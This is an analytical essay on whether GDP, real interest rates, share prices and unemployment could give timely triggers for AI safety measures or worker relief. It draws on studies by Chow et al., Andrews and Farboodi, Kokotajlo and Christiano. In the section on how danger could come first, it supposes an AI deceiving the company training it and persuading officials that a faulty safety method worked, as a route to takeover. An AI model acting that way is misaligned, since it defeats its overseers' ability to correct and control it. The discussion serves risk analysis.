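Attributing changes in employment to AI may become harder as AI's effects grow. Most of these studies compare exposed workers with workers whom AI hardly affects. If AI spread to nearly every occupation and employment fell in all of them together, the gap between the two groups could stay small. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that, using their method, they would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if it was similar in both groups.

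## Do financial markets give an earlier warning?

Bond and share prices avoid most of the delays in official data. They are available immediately, are not revised, and depend on what investors expect in the years ahead, so they could react to transformative AI before it changed GDP. The most promising market indicator is the real interest rate on government debt, which is the return after inflation. The yield on US Treasury inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) measures this rate, because their payments rise with consumer prices.

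### Why real interest rates should rise

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make people rich or to kill them. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and the same goes for someone who expects to be dead. With fewer savings on offer, borrowers have to pay more for them. The standard formula is the Ramsey rule:

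r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. The rate ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. The parameter γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

If ρ = 1% and γ = 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 1 + 2 = 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also consider 30% growth, which gives 31%. Real rates in their historical data never went above 5%.

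Investors would not be certain. Suppose they see a 20% chance that growth jumps to 10% immediately and stays there, and an 80% chance that it stays at 2%. After ten years of 2% growth, people are 1.22 times as rich as today, so a dollar is worth 1/1.22 = 0.82 of what it is worth now. After ten years of 10% growth, it is worth only 0.37. The average is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.73, which is what steady growth of 3.2% would give, so the ten-year real rate is 4.2%. Using average growth of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6% would give a rate of 4.6%, which is too high because it ignores how much more people need the money if growth stays slow.

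The same method works for extinction, where the dollar is worth nothing.

| Bond | Growth certain to stay at 2% | 20% chance of 10% growth | 20% chance of extinction before repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 3.0% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 30-year | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Even infinite growth in the fast case would raise the 30-year rate by only 0.74 points, because four-fifths of the bond's value comes from the slow case. A low long-term rate is therefore good evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is likely, but much weaker evidence that they give it no chance. Chow and colleagues accept that uncertainty matters, but report that rates would still have been substantially higher if investors had believed the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, whose 2022 version had a median date of 2040.

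### Does growth raise real rates in practice?

To test the link, Chow and colleagues used professional forecasts of ten-year growth and inflation for up to 89 countries. They measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and elsewhere by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk. The table shows how much higher the real rate was for each extra percentage point of expected GDP growth.

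| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, points | Ordinary bonds, points |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Change between consecutive surveys | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.89 |

All of these are positive and statistically significant, and the results for consumption growth are similar. Some earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship. Chow and colleagues blame the way those studies estimated expected inflation, usually by extending past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have predicted inflation of 3.7% for the year ahead, while forecasters expected 2.7%.

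Real interest rates are linked to expected growth, but changes in expected growth explain at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The researchers also dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so applying their estimates to a jump of 8 or 28 points extrapolates far beyond their data. They reply that growth of 30% would outweigh everything else that moves interest rates. They may well be right about 30%, but Halperin conceded in an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that even growth of 5% would be hard to infer from interest rates.

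There is hardly any direct evidence of how markets would respond to a risk of extinction. The best evidence Chow and colleagues could find is about individuals. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, for example, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less when they expect to die young, but it is weak evidence of how bond traders would react to a risk to everyone.

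### Yields fell when new AI models came out

If investors took transformative AI seriously, news of faster progress should push real interest rates up. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on both ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) fell instead. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted for about six weeks after the release. Most of it began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some models.

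To check whether this was chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Changes as extreme as the real ones appeared in about 4% of the sets when they measured yields from three weeks before each date to three weeks after, and in 13% with six weeks on each side. Both figures are adjusted for the number of maturities tested.

They then sorted the releases using forecasts from the website Metaculus. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where the chance figures drop to 0.7% and 4%, and there was no clear change in the second. The pattern survived controls for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, but removing certain pairs or trios of releases made it statistically insignificant.

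Taken at face value, the standard theory implies that good news about AI made investors expect less growth or worry less about extinction. With γ = 2, each release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, for a total of 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that three years of AI progress convinced investors that most of normal growth would disappear. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives.

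One objection is that the gains from AI go to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI enriches people who own risky assets, while those whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer. Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that asset prices roughly reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would dominate, and that 30% growth would have to benefit the whole economy. Maresca's model shows that the first part of this answer depends on who buys bonds.

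Other economists think the rich would save much of their gains, which would push interest rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around model releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it. Björkegren, however, found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone could download.

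Economic models that allow for risk and inequality disagree even about the direction:

| Model | What happens to growth | What happens to the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey rule with γ = 1 | Rises from 2% to 10% | Rises from 3% to 11% |
| Maresca (2026) | Rises from 2% to 11% | Falls to near zero |
| Wachter and Wachter | Expected to be about 7%, with large risks | Rises by about half a point |

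Maresca had earlier reached nearly the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, because wealth will determine their share of the automated economy, and one-year rates rise to 10–16%. A safety trigger that waits for real rates to rise would work under this model but fail under the later one.

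### Real yields in late 2026

The real yield on ten-year TIPS rose from about −1.1% in mid-2021 to 1.9% in April 2026, according to State Street. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports that it had reached 2.91% by 2 December. The Transformation Tracker grades its real-rate indicator as only "mild" evidence.

In the simple model above, the rise of one percentage point since April is what would happen if investors went from ignoring transformative AI to seeing a 17% chance that growth jumps to 10% for the next decade, or if they came to see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. The rise could also have nothing to do with either. Chow and colleagues fitted a line through past real rates and the growth that followed, though they warn against taking the fit seriously. Extended to a real rate of 2.9%, the line would predict growth of about 4% a year, which is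 fast for a rich country but far from transformative.

The most popular AI-related explanation for higher interest rates is borrowing by technology companies. Robertson (2026) reported in August, in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, that real borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also blames technology companies. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment of $7.6 trillion over five years, according to Reuters. But this borrowing would push up rates even if the investments turned out badly.

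Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames high long-term Treasury yields on government deficits rather than AI borrowing. In early November, AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules on data centres, yet these yields hardly moved. Brooks argues that they should have dropped if AI borrowing had been holding them up. The test is fair but covers only one week. Brooks's earlier post, *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), has broader evidence. In US data on saving and investment, government borrowing is large by historical standards, while company borrowing is well below its level in the early 2000s. Rogoff, in *Dollar Downgrade*, similarly sees a shift in demand away from long-dated US debt.

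Central banks also affect real yields. 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a Chinese market report based on Bloomberg data, says that inflation-linked bonds around the world lost 1.91% in a month, while ordinary government bonds lost 0.43%. Expected US inflation over ten years fell from 2.36% to 2.15%. The report cites cheaper oil, fears that AI investment would slow, and central banks that seemed readier to raise rates. Real yields were under upward pressure even as investors grew more worried about growth, which is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts.

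Chow and colleagues anticipated this problem. They use bonds of ten years or more because, they point out, a central bank that raises real rates slows growth in the short run, and fast growth raises real rates only in the long run. But Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, finds that monetary policy can also move long-term real rates, because people form their expectations from the inflation they have lived through.

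Deficits, AI borrowing and tight monetary policy can together probably explain most of the rise. Nobody has shown how much each contributes, so expected AI growth could easily be having a small effect too.

### Share prices and AI investment

Share prices get more attention than interest rates but are a worse guide. Fear of extinction should lower them, because extinction would make shares worthless, while hopes of growth may raise them. Chow and colleagues add that governments might seize the profits, and that the company that builds transformative AI may not be publicly listed.

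Faster growth may not raise share prices anyway. If dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy for ever, and there is no risk, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. Putting in the Ramsey rule gives

price ÷ dividend = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the answer is 100 whatever the growth rate. With γ = 2, it is 33 when growth is 2% and 9 when growth is 10%, because faster growth makes investors discount future dividends much more heavily. Economists disagree on whether γ is above or below one. In practice, Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in the S&P 500 index or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around AI model releases.

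Share prices can also react to stories. In February 2026 they fell after the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo, dated June 2028, about mass white-collar layoffs, and some observers blamed the memo, according to the Mercatus Center. The fall might have set off a relief trigger tied to share prices, even though the layoffs in the memo were fictional.

Wachter and Wachter use technology firms' AI spending to infer expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, far more than bond yields seem to imply. The two could be consistent, because in their model high risk keeps the safe interest rate low and gives shares an extra 3 percentage points of expected return. The firms' executives may also be more optimistic than bond investors.

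### Setting a threshold

Raising the threshold of a trigger based on real yields would reduce false alarms but make the trigger more likely to miss transformative AI. If the threshold were a ten-year real yield of 3.5%, another rise like the one since April would set it off, whatever the cause. A threshold of 6% would be above anything in Chow and colleagues' historical data, so deficits alone would be less likely to push yields that high. But in the simple model, a yield starting from 3% would reach 6% only if investors saw a 47% chance that growth was about to jump to 10%. For the trigger to give five years' warning of the jump, they would need to be 79% sure of it.

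Markets might be slow to price in transformative AI. Chow and colleagues say that low interest rates mean either that transformative AI is far off or that markets are badly wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise. They put the potential gains in the Treasury market alone at $1 trillion, which is a strong incentive to correct a mistake. The incentive is weaker for a trader who foresees extinction, because the trade pays off only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the winnings.

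A rise in real yields would not show which outcome investors expected, and each outcome calls for a different response. Andrews and Farboodi describe a partial check that compares the prices of ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should not change the ratio of their prices. If the ratio moves, something else has changed, such as expected inflation. The check can rule out extinction as the sole cause of a rise in yields, but a steady ratio would not prove that extinction was the cause, because the prospect of a post-scarcity economy in which money no longer mattered would also leave the ratio steady.

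Real yields are even less useful for triggering economic relief. They do not measure who has lost income, and in Maresca's 2026 model they fall as AI makes workers' labour less valuable. Official unemployment figures are only a few weeks old when published, so replacing them with a market price would improve a relief trigger very little.

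## Could AI become dangerous before the economy visibly changes?

Faster statistics and market prices can only give earlier warning of an economic change. If AI became dangerous before growth accelerated, a safety trigger based on growth would fail even with perfect, instant data. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that danger is reasonably likely to come first, and in a later review of the essay he calls it probable. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects somewhat weaker AI to transform the economy first, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version.

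Relief triggers largely escape this objection. AI takes away people's incomes through employers' decisions, so the harm is itself an economic change.

### Two effects of the same cause

Kokotajlo starts from the point of no return, the moment after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Both this and faster growth would be effects of more capable AI. Some capabilities accelerate growth after a delay, and others, perhaps overlapping with the first, lead to the point of no return after a different delay. Growth gives a usable warning only if

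date of growth-producing capabilities + adoption delay + publication delay + response time

comes before

date of dangerous capabilities + delay until the point of no return.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth-producing and dangerous capabilities appear on the same day. Firms take three years to adopt AI widely, but the point of no return comes after one year, so growth accelerates two years after that point. GDP data take about seven months to show even a very large jump clearly, and a government might need a year to respond. The warning would be useful only if the growth-producing capabilities came at least three years and seven months before the dangerous ones.

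Kokotajlo accepts that growth could accelerate first, even years earlier, but he argues that anyone who relies on growth as a warning has to show that the two sets of capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. That seems right, and it is hard to think of anything other than AI that would accelerate world growth in the next few decades. But growth also contributes to AI progress, because AI companies use their revenue to pay for the computing that trains the next model, which gives them a reason to sell the models they have. The point of no return is also hard to observe. Kokotajlo expects influence to shrink gradually rather than in a single day, so people might disagree about whether that point had passed.

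### How the danger could come first

A company or government might use its best AI itself instead of selling it. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which growth stays ordinary because rival powers keep most good AI research off the market. Companies would find this hard to afford. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year, which exceeds its run-rate revenue. A company with those commitments can't keep its best models to itself for long unless investors are willing to pay for it. A government could, and even a company might manage it for several months.

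Taking power may also require fewer skills than automating an economy. To automate an economy, AI has to do a huge variety of jobs for less than people charge. A single very capable system could guide a political faction even if it cost $1 million a day to run. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Few employers would use it to replace someone who costs $50 an hour. If we assume its price falls tenfold every year, it would reach $50 in about 2.3 years, and most of the effect on growth would come after that.

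The AI might not need to take power openly if it could neutralise the people trying to restrain it, for example by persuading officials that a faulty safety method had worked. In 2020 Kokotajlo described these people as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". The group is larger now, which makes neutralising it harder. Nobody has good evidence of how difficult such a takeover would be, so this part of the argument shows little more than that one is possible.

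The case that AI could become dangerous before the economy visibly changes is stronger for catastrophes that don't require a takeover. Kokotajlo points out that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth. Nuclear technology also became destructive before it became economically useful. The first nuclear weapons date from 1945, about a decade before nuclear power stations began to supply electricity grids.

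Slow adoption would delay growth even if AI companies sold every system they had. *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026), reports that electricity had its full effect on productivity growth in US manufacturing only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power station opened. Investment in computing took around a decade to appear in industries' productivity figures. AI may spread faster because companies can distribute software at almost no cost. But even if it spread five times as fast as computing, growth would lag investment by about two years.

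Regulation could further delay AI's economic effects. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will keep AI from changing housing or medicine until it is powerful enough to transform politics. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* concludes that AI could improve gradually over many years without much economic effect. In that case, the danger would come before economic growth, even without a sudden leap in capabilities.

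Christiano remains unconvinced. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's main reply is that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy a system widely in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This is plausible for software that replaces office work, but less so for anything that needs new factories, robots or permits.

### European conquest

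Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. On the estimates he uses, world output was still roughly following its ancient trend. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Many of the conquered peoples had therefore passed the point of no return before a change in world GDP could have served as a warning.

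In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* at the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic who is evidently Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. He used population data and treated 0.14% a year as very fast for the period. At that rate, the population would have multiplied more than 4,000 times from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas typical estimates are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo replied with world GDP figures in which some earlier centuries had grown just as fast, but he conceded that the example is weaker support for a gap between growth and the point of no return than he had thought.

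The two also agreed on more than they expected. In the critic's modern version of the example, US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and observers recognise a new era only at the end of the second doubling. The critic would not have been surprised if this happened. Growth would average about 4.7% a year in the first period and 10.4% in the second. Economists using modern quarterly data should notice the change sooner. If the old trend were 2%, they would have an even chance of detecting a rise to 4.7% after about five quarters, though they might still attribute it to a recovery or a boom.

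### Christiano's doubling criterion

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI's effects go from modest to transformative. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, since 1.19⁴ ≈ 2. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

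The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to matter, and then take over the economy almost at once. Christiano answers with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that

total output = human output + AI output

If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from 100% to about 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which is already enough to double the economy if human output also grows a little. In the table, human output grows by 3% a year, and AI output either triples or grows tenfold each year. Year 5 is the first year in which total output doubles.

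| Year | Growth if AI output triples every year, % | Growth if AI output rises tenfold every year, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 53.3 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 101.5 | 100 |

If AI output triples each year, economic output more than doubles over the first four years. A safety trigger set at 10% annual economic growth would go off soon after the end of year 2, about two years before the start of year 5, when economic output doubles within a single year. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, economic output rises by only 26% in the first four years, and the same trigger would go off after year 5 had started. How useful economic growth is as a warning therefore depends heavily on how fast AI output grows, with the dividing line at roughly a threefold increase each year.

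Christiano thought AI output was already growing faster than that when he wrote the reply, but he expected several things to slow it. People and AI are more productive together than apart, chips and power stations take time to build, and investment can't keep multiplying once it is very large. He also thought progress could accelerate if AI companies put half of their AI labour into AI research. This could happen once AI did the work of millions of people, whereas transforming the economy would take the equivalent of billions. A few million workers are about 0.1% of the world's workforce, so they would hardly affect GDP. How much research would accelerate is a separate question, and the answer is very uncertain.

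Christiano, the leading advocate of the slow view, originally put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. By his criterion, a takeoff is fast if the four-year doubling does not come first. In the reply he raised his estimate to 40–50%, although most of that was for scenarios close to the dividing line.

### What the evidence up to late 2026 suggests

Christiano judges whether takeoff will be slow by how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer depends on how one values investments in future AI.

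Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), about 12 times as much as a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*). By 31 October its run-rate revenue, which extends recent sales to a full year, was about $81 billion. This growth clearly supports the idea that profitable weaker systems spread first, though that run rate is less than 0.1% of world output.

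A twelvefold increase is well above Christiano's dividing line, but one company's growth overstates the industry's because some customers switch from rivals. The forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled or quadrupled in 2025. Anthropic's growth has slowed. Its run rate was approaching $45 billion in early May 2026, according to the same post, and reached $81 billion just under six months later. At that pace it would slightly more than triple in a year, which is almost exactly on the line. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

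If revenue triples every year, $81 billion would grow to $10 trillion in early 2031. If the whole industry earns three times as much as Anthropic, it would reach that level a year earlier. Transformative AI that arrived in 2028 would therefore come well before revenue reached the scale Christiano had in mind. The doubling criterion leads to a similar conclusion. If world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. Growth is therefore less likely to provide a warning if dangerous AI arrives soon.

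Investment is further along than revenue. Vanguard, an asset manager, finds that AI investment as a share of GDP rose by about 1.1 percentage points by the fourth year of the boom, generally a steeper rise than in four earlier investment booms. In the third quarter of 2026, US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, and total business investment at 12.7%, according to first estimates reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026).

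US GDP growth still looks ordinary. BEA now reports 4.3% for the third quarter, not far above the average of 3.1% a year since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Growth also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Brown, but had almost stopped by the end of that year. Much of the AI equipment was imported, so its net contribution to GDP was modest, and Econbrowser attributes most of the third quarter's improvement to inventories.

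Christiano has been right that weaker systems would earn a lot of money and attract huge investment, and Kokotajlo has been right so far that GDP is a poor measure of AI's progress. The figures are not enough to determine which of them is right about the point of no return, but they show that AI companies' revenue is more informative about AI than GDP is.

### Why GDP could miss a change that has already spread

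National accounts may not show all of AI's effects, even after it is widely used. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) describes several gaps in these accounts, most of which predate AI.

Many people use AI for free. As of May 2025, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so around 4% were paying for it. The rest may have benefited a great deal, but the national accounts do not count free services as household consumption.

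Businesses mostly buy AI as an intermediate input, something they use up in making another product. GDP counts only the final product, to avoid counting the input twice. Suppose a law firm sells $100 million of services to households and replaces $5 million of its staff's work with $5 million of AI. The law firm now adds $95 million of value and the AI company adds $5 million, so the total is still $100 million. GDP changes only if the firm produces more, or if statisticians recognise that its services have improved. Tables of what industries buy from each other would not help much either, because statistical agencies usually record AI purchases together with other software.

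Price indexes are another weak point. Statisticians measure real output by dividing spending by a price index, which should fall when a product gets better at the same price. If a $20 subscription becomes twice as useful and the index doesn't change, the accounts miss a doubling of real output from that subscription. If AI services for final users made up 1% of GDP and all improved this much in a year, the accounts would understate that year's growth by about one percentage point. Quality adjustment works best for goods with stable, visible features, such as cars, but AI services change quickly and have few such features.

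AI can also change how organisations work without changing what they sell. Qantas, for example, uses it to plan flight routes that burn less fuel. National accounts would eventually show the savings as total factor productivity, but not where they came from. Recorded output would sometimes fall. If a chatbot settles a medical question that used to require a paid appointment, GDP is lower even though the patient is no worse off. Statistical agencies often value public services at what they cost to provide, so an office that does the same work with fewer staff may appear to produce less.

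Together, these gaps could perhaps hide a rise in growth of one or two percentage points, but not easily growth of 20% a year that involved new factories, power stations and robots, since statisticians count physical goods fairly well. The gaps also matter less for relief triggers, because counting unemployed people does not require a price index.

### The productivity J-curve

Businesses have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. They retrain staff, redesign workflows and connect software. This work is an investment, but it is often recorded as an ordinary expense. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or fall at first and rise sharply later, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

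In this invented example, an economy works the same number of hours every year. "Full output" includes the unmeasured investment.

| Year | Full output | Unmeasured investment | Measured output | Growth of full output, % | Growth of measured output, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 102 | 3 | 99 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 104 | 6 | 98 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 107 | 6 | 101 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
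| 4 | 111 | 4 | 107 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 115 | 2 | 113 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Measured growth understates true growth while unmeasured investment is rising and overstates it once that investment falls. A safety trigger set at 5% measured growth would go off in the fourth year, although true growth never reaches 4%.

There is some evidence for this pattern. McElheran and colleagues, whose work Brault and colleagues summarise, studied tens of thousands of US manufacturing plants and firms and found that those that adopted AI became less productive in the short term but gained later. In experiments with individual tasks, by contrast, AI assistants immediately cut the time needed for writing, document preparation and programming by roughly 30–60%. Such gains have not reached national figures, perhaps partly because companies have not yet reorganised around AI, but early adopters are also unusual, and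 many tasks may be hard for AI to learn.

Erik Brynjolfsson, director of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, thinks the United States is already moving into the "harvest phase". In February 2026, he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Forecasters then expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%, but BEA has since put it at 0.2%. If he used a similar forecast, his productivity estimate was probably too high.

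The J-curve could delay recognition of a moderate improvement by some years, but it could not hide explosive growth for long. To hide ten percentage points of growth in a single year, unmeasured investment would have to rise by about 10% of output, and by a similar amount again the next year. Most current AI spending is on chips and data centres, which the national accounts include.

### When slow sectors dominate spending

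GDP growth is roughly an average of growth in different sectors, weighted by how much people spend on each. As AI makes some products very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their money on them and more on whatever remains scarce, such as housing or personal care. The fastest-growing sectors then count for less in the average.

Suppose AI-driven sectors grow by 30% a year and the others by 1%. If each group has half of spending, the economy grows by 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 1 = 15.5%. Once the fast sectors' share has fallen to 10%, growth is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the groups, this shift would take about nine years.

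The same logic limits the effect of even complete automation of office work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites an illustrative calculation by the economist Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, taken to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. A standard model gives this result if cognitive work becomes unlimited and the elasticity between it and everything else is 0.2:

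(1/(1 − 0.5))^(0.2/0.8) = 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19

With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double instead of rising 19%, so the estimate depends heavily on how much the economy relies on its other inputs. But if the 19% figure is right and the change takes 20 years, annual growth rises by only about 0.9 points. Distinguishing that increase from noise would take roughly a decade of data.

AI that could do all cognitive work could presumably also plan cyberattacks, design pathogens and carry out AI research. In this scenario, a safety trigger based on growth would never go off, even though the technology was public, arrived gradually and spread quickly. This seems a stronger argument against relying on GDP than Kokotajlo's scenarios of political takeover, because it requires no assumptions about AI's goals.

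### Which dangers growth could reveal

Growth data are most useful for dangers that require a large physical economy. If AI could threaten people only after robots had built many factories, power stations and weapons, output and investment would rise first. They would also rise first if people lost influence gradually because AI did most of the work and its owners received most of the income, though a falling labour share might be a better sign than GDP. Both changes would probably take years, leaving time for the data to arrive.

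A danger that needs only a few copies of a capable AI system would not show up in economic growth figures. An engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI that deceives the company training it might involve only a few million dollars' worth of computing. AI persuasion tools that make it harder for the public to agree on what is true, another of Kokotajlo's routes to the point of no return, would not show up in GDP either.

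A safety rule should therefore treat a sustained rise in economic growth to 10% a year as a good reason to tighten safeguards, but it should not treat growth of 2% or 3% as a reason to relax them.

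## Can unemployment figures trigger economic relief in time?

A relief trigger only has to detect that people are losing income, and the unemployment rate measures the most familiar kind of income loss, losing a job, within about three weeks. Two AI companies and several members of Congress want to tie help for workers to this rate or a similar indicator.

### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), published in June, sorts possible US policies into three tiers, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. It uses this rate because people understand it, the government measures it regularly, and it directly reflects the labour market. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's shorter companion piece, adds that if growth and unemployment accelerate together, high unemployment is the strongest single sign that much of society is not sharing in the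 gains.

| Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people who have run out of benefits or cannot find a first job, rules on how fast firms replace workers |
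| Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement and new taxes, possibly with a basic income or public funds that own shares in AI |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. The rules on replacing workers would protect jobs but not address whether the AI is safe.

This scale is still too rough for a government to apply as a rule. Anthropic does not say how long unemployment must stay at a given level, or who decides when it has reached that level. "Historical peaks" could mean the 10.0% of October 2009, the nearly 15% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. A strict 10% threshold would also trigger relief very late. The Great Recession began in December 2007, but unemployment did not reach its peak of 10.0% until 22 months later.

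Anthropic would also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, because people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. It sets no thresholds for these measures, and its framework has no rule for when they conflict with the unemployment rate. They already do, since the labour share is at a record low while unemployment is about 4%.

The framework proposes more money for statistical agencies, surveys designed to track AI, and a requirement that AI companies report how customers use their models and what happens to workers. It also proposes a small government unit to track AI in each sector of the economy and flag the signals that should trigger a response. Anthropic compares this unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, which the US government created for the transition after the Second World War.

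OpenAI's April 2026 plan sounds more automatic. Cabili (2026), in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*, explains that income support, wage insurance and cash payments would start once measures of AI-related job displacement crossed set limits, without a new law each time, and would wind down as the labour market recovered. OpenAI's own summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, names neither the measure nor the limit. According to *Policy Analysis*, an anonymous critique, the full document does not settle who would choose them either. OpenAI's page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory", so the gaps are understandable, but nobody can test the trigger until its limit is given as a number.

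The bills in Congress are more specific. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Casar, 2026) announces Representative Casar's bill, which would tax large AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment and use the revenue to pay for public jobs.

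### The trigger that already exists

The United States has had an automatic relief trigger since 1970. Each state runs its own unemployment insurance, which in most states pays for up to 26 weeks. A joint federal and state programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment in the state is high. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, set out its thresholds:

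| Measure | Level needed | Comparison with the same period in the past two years | Extra weeks | Compulsory for states? |
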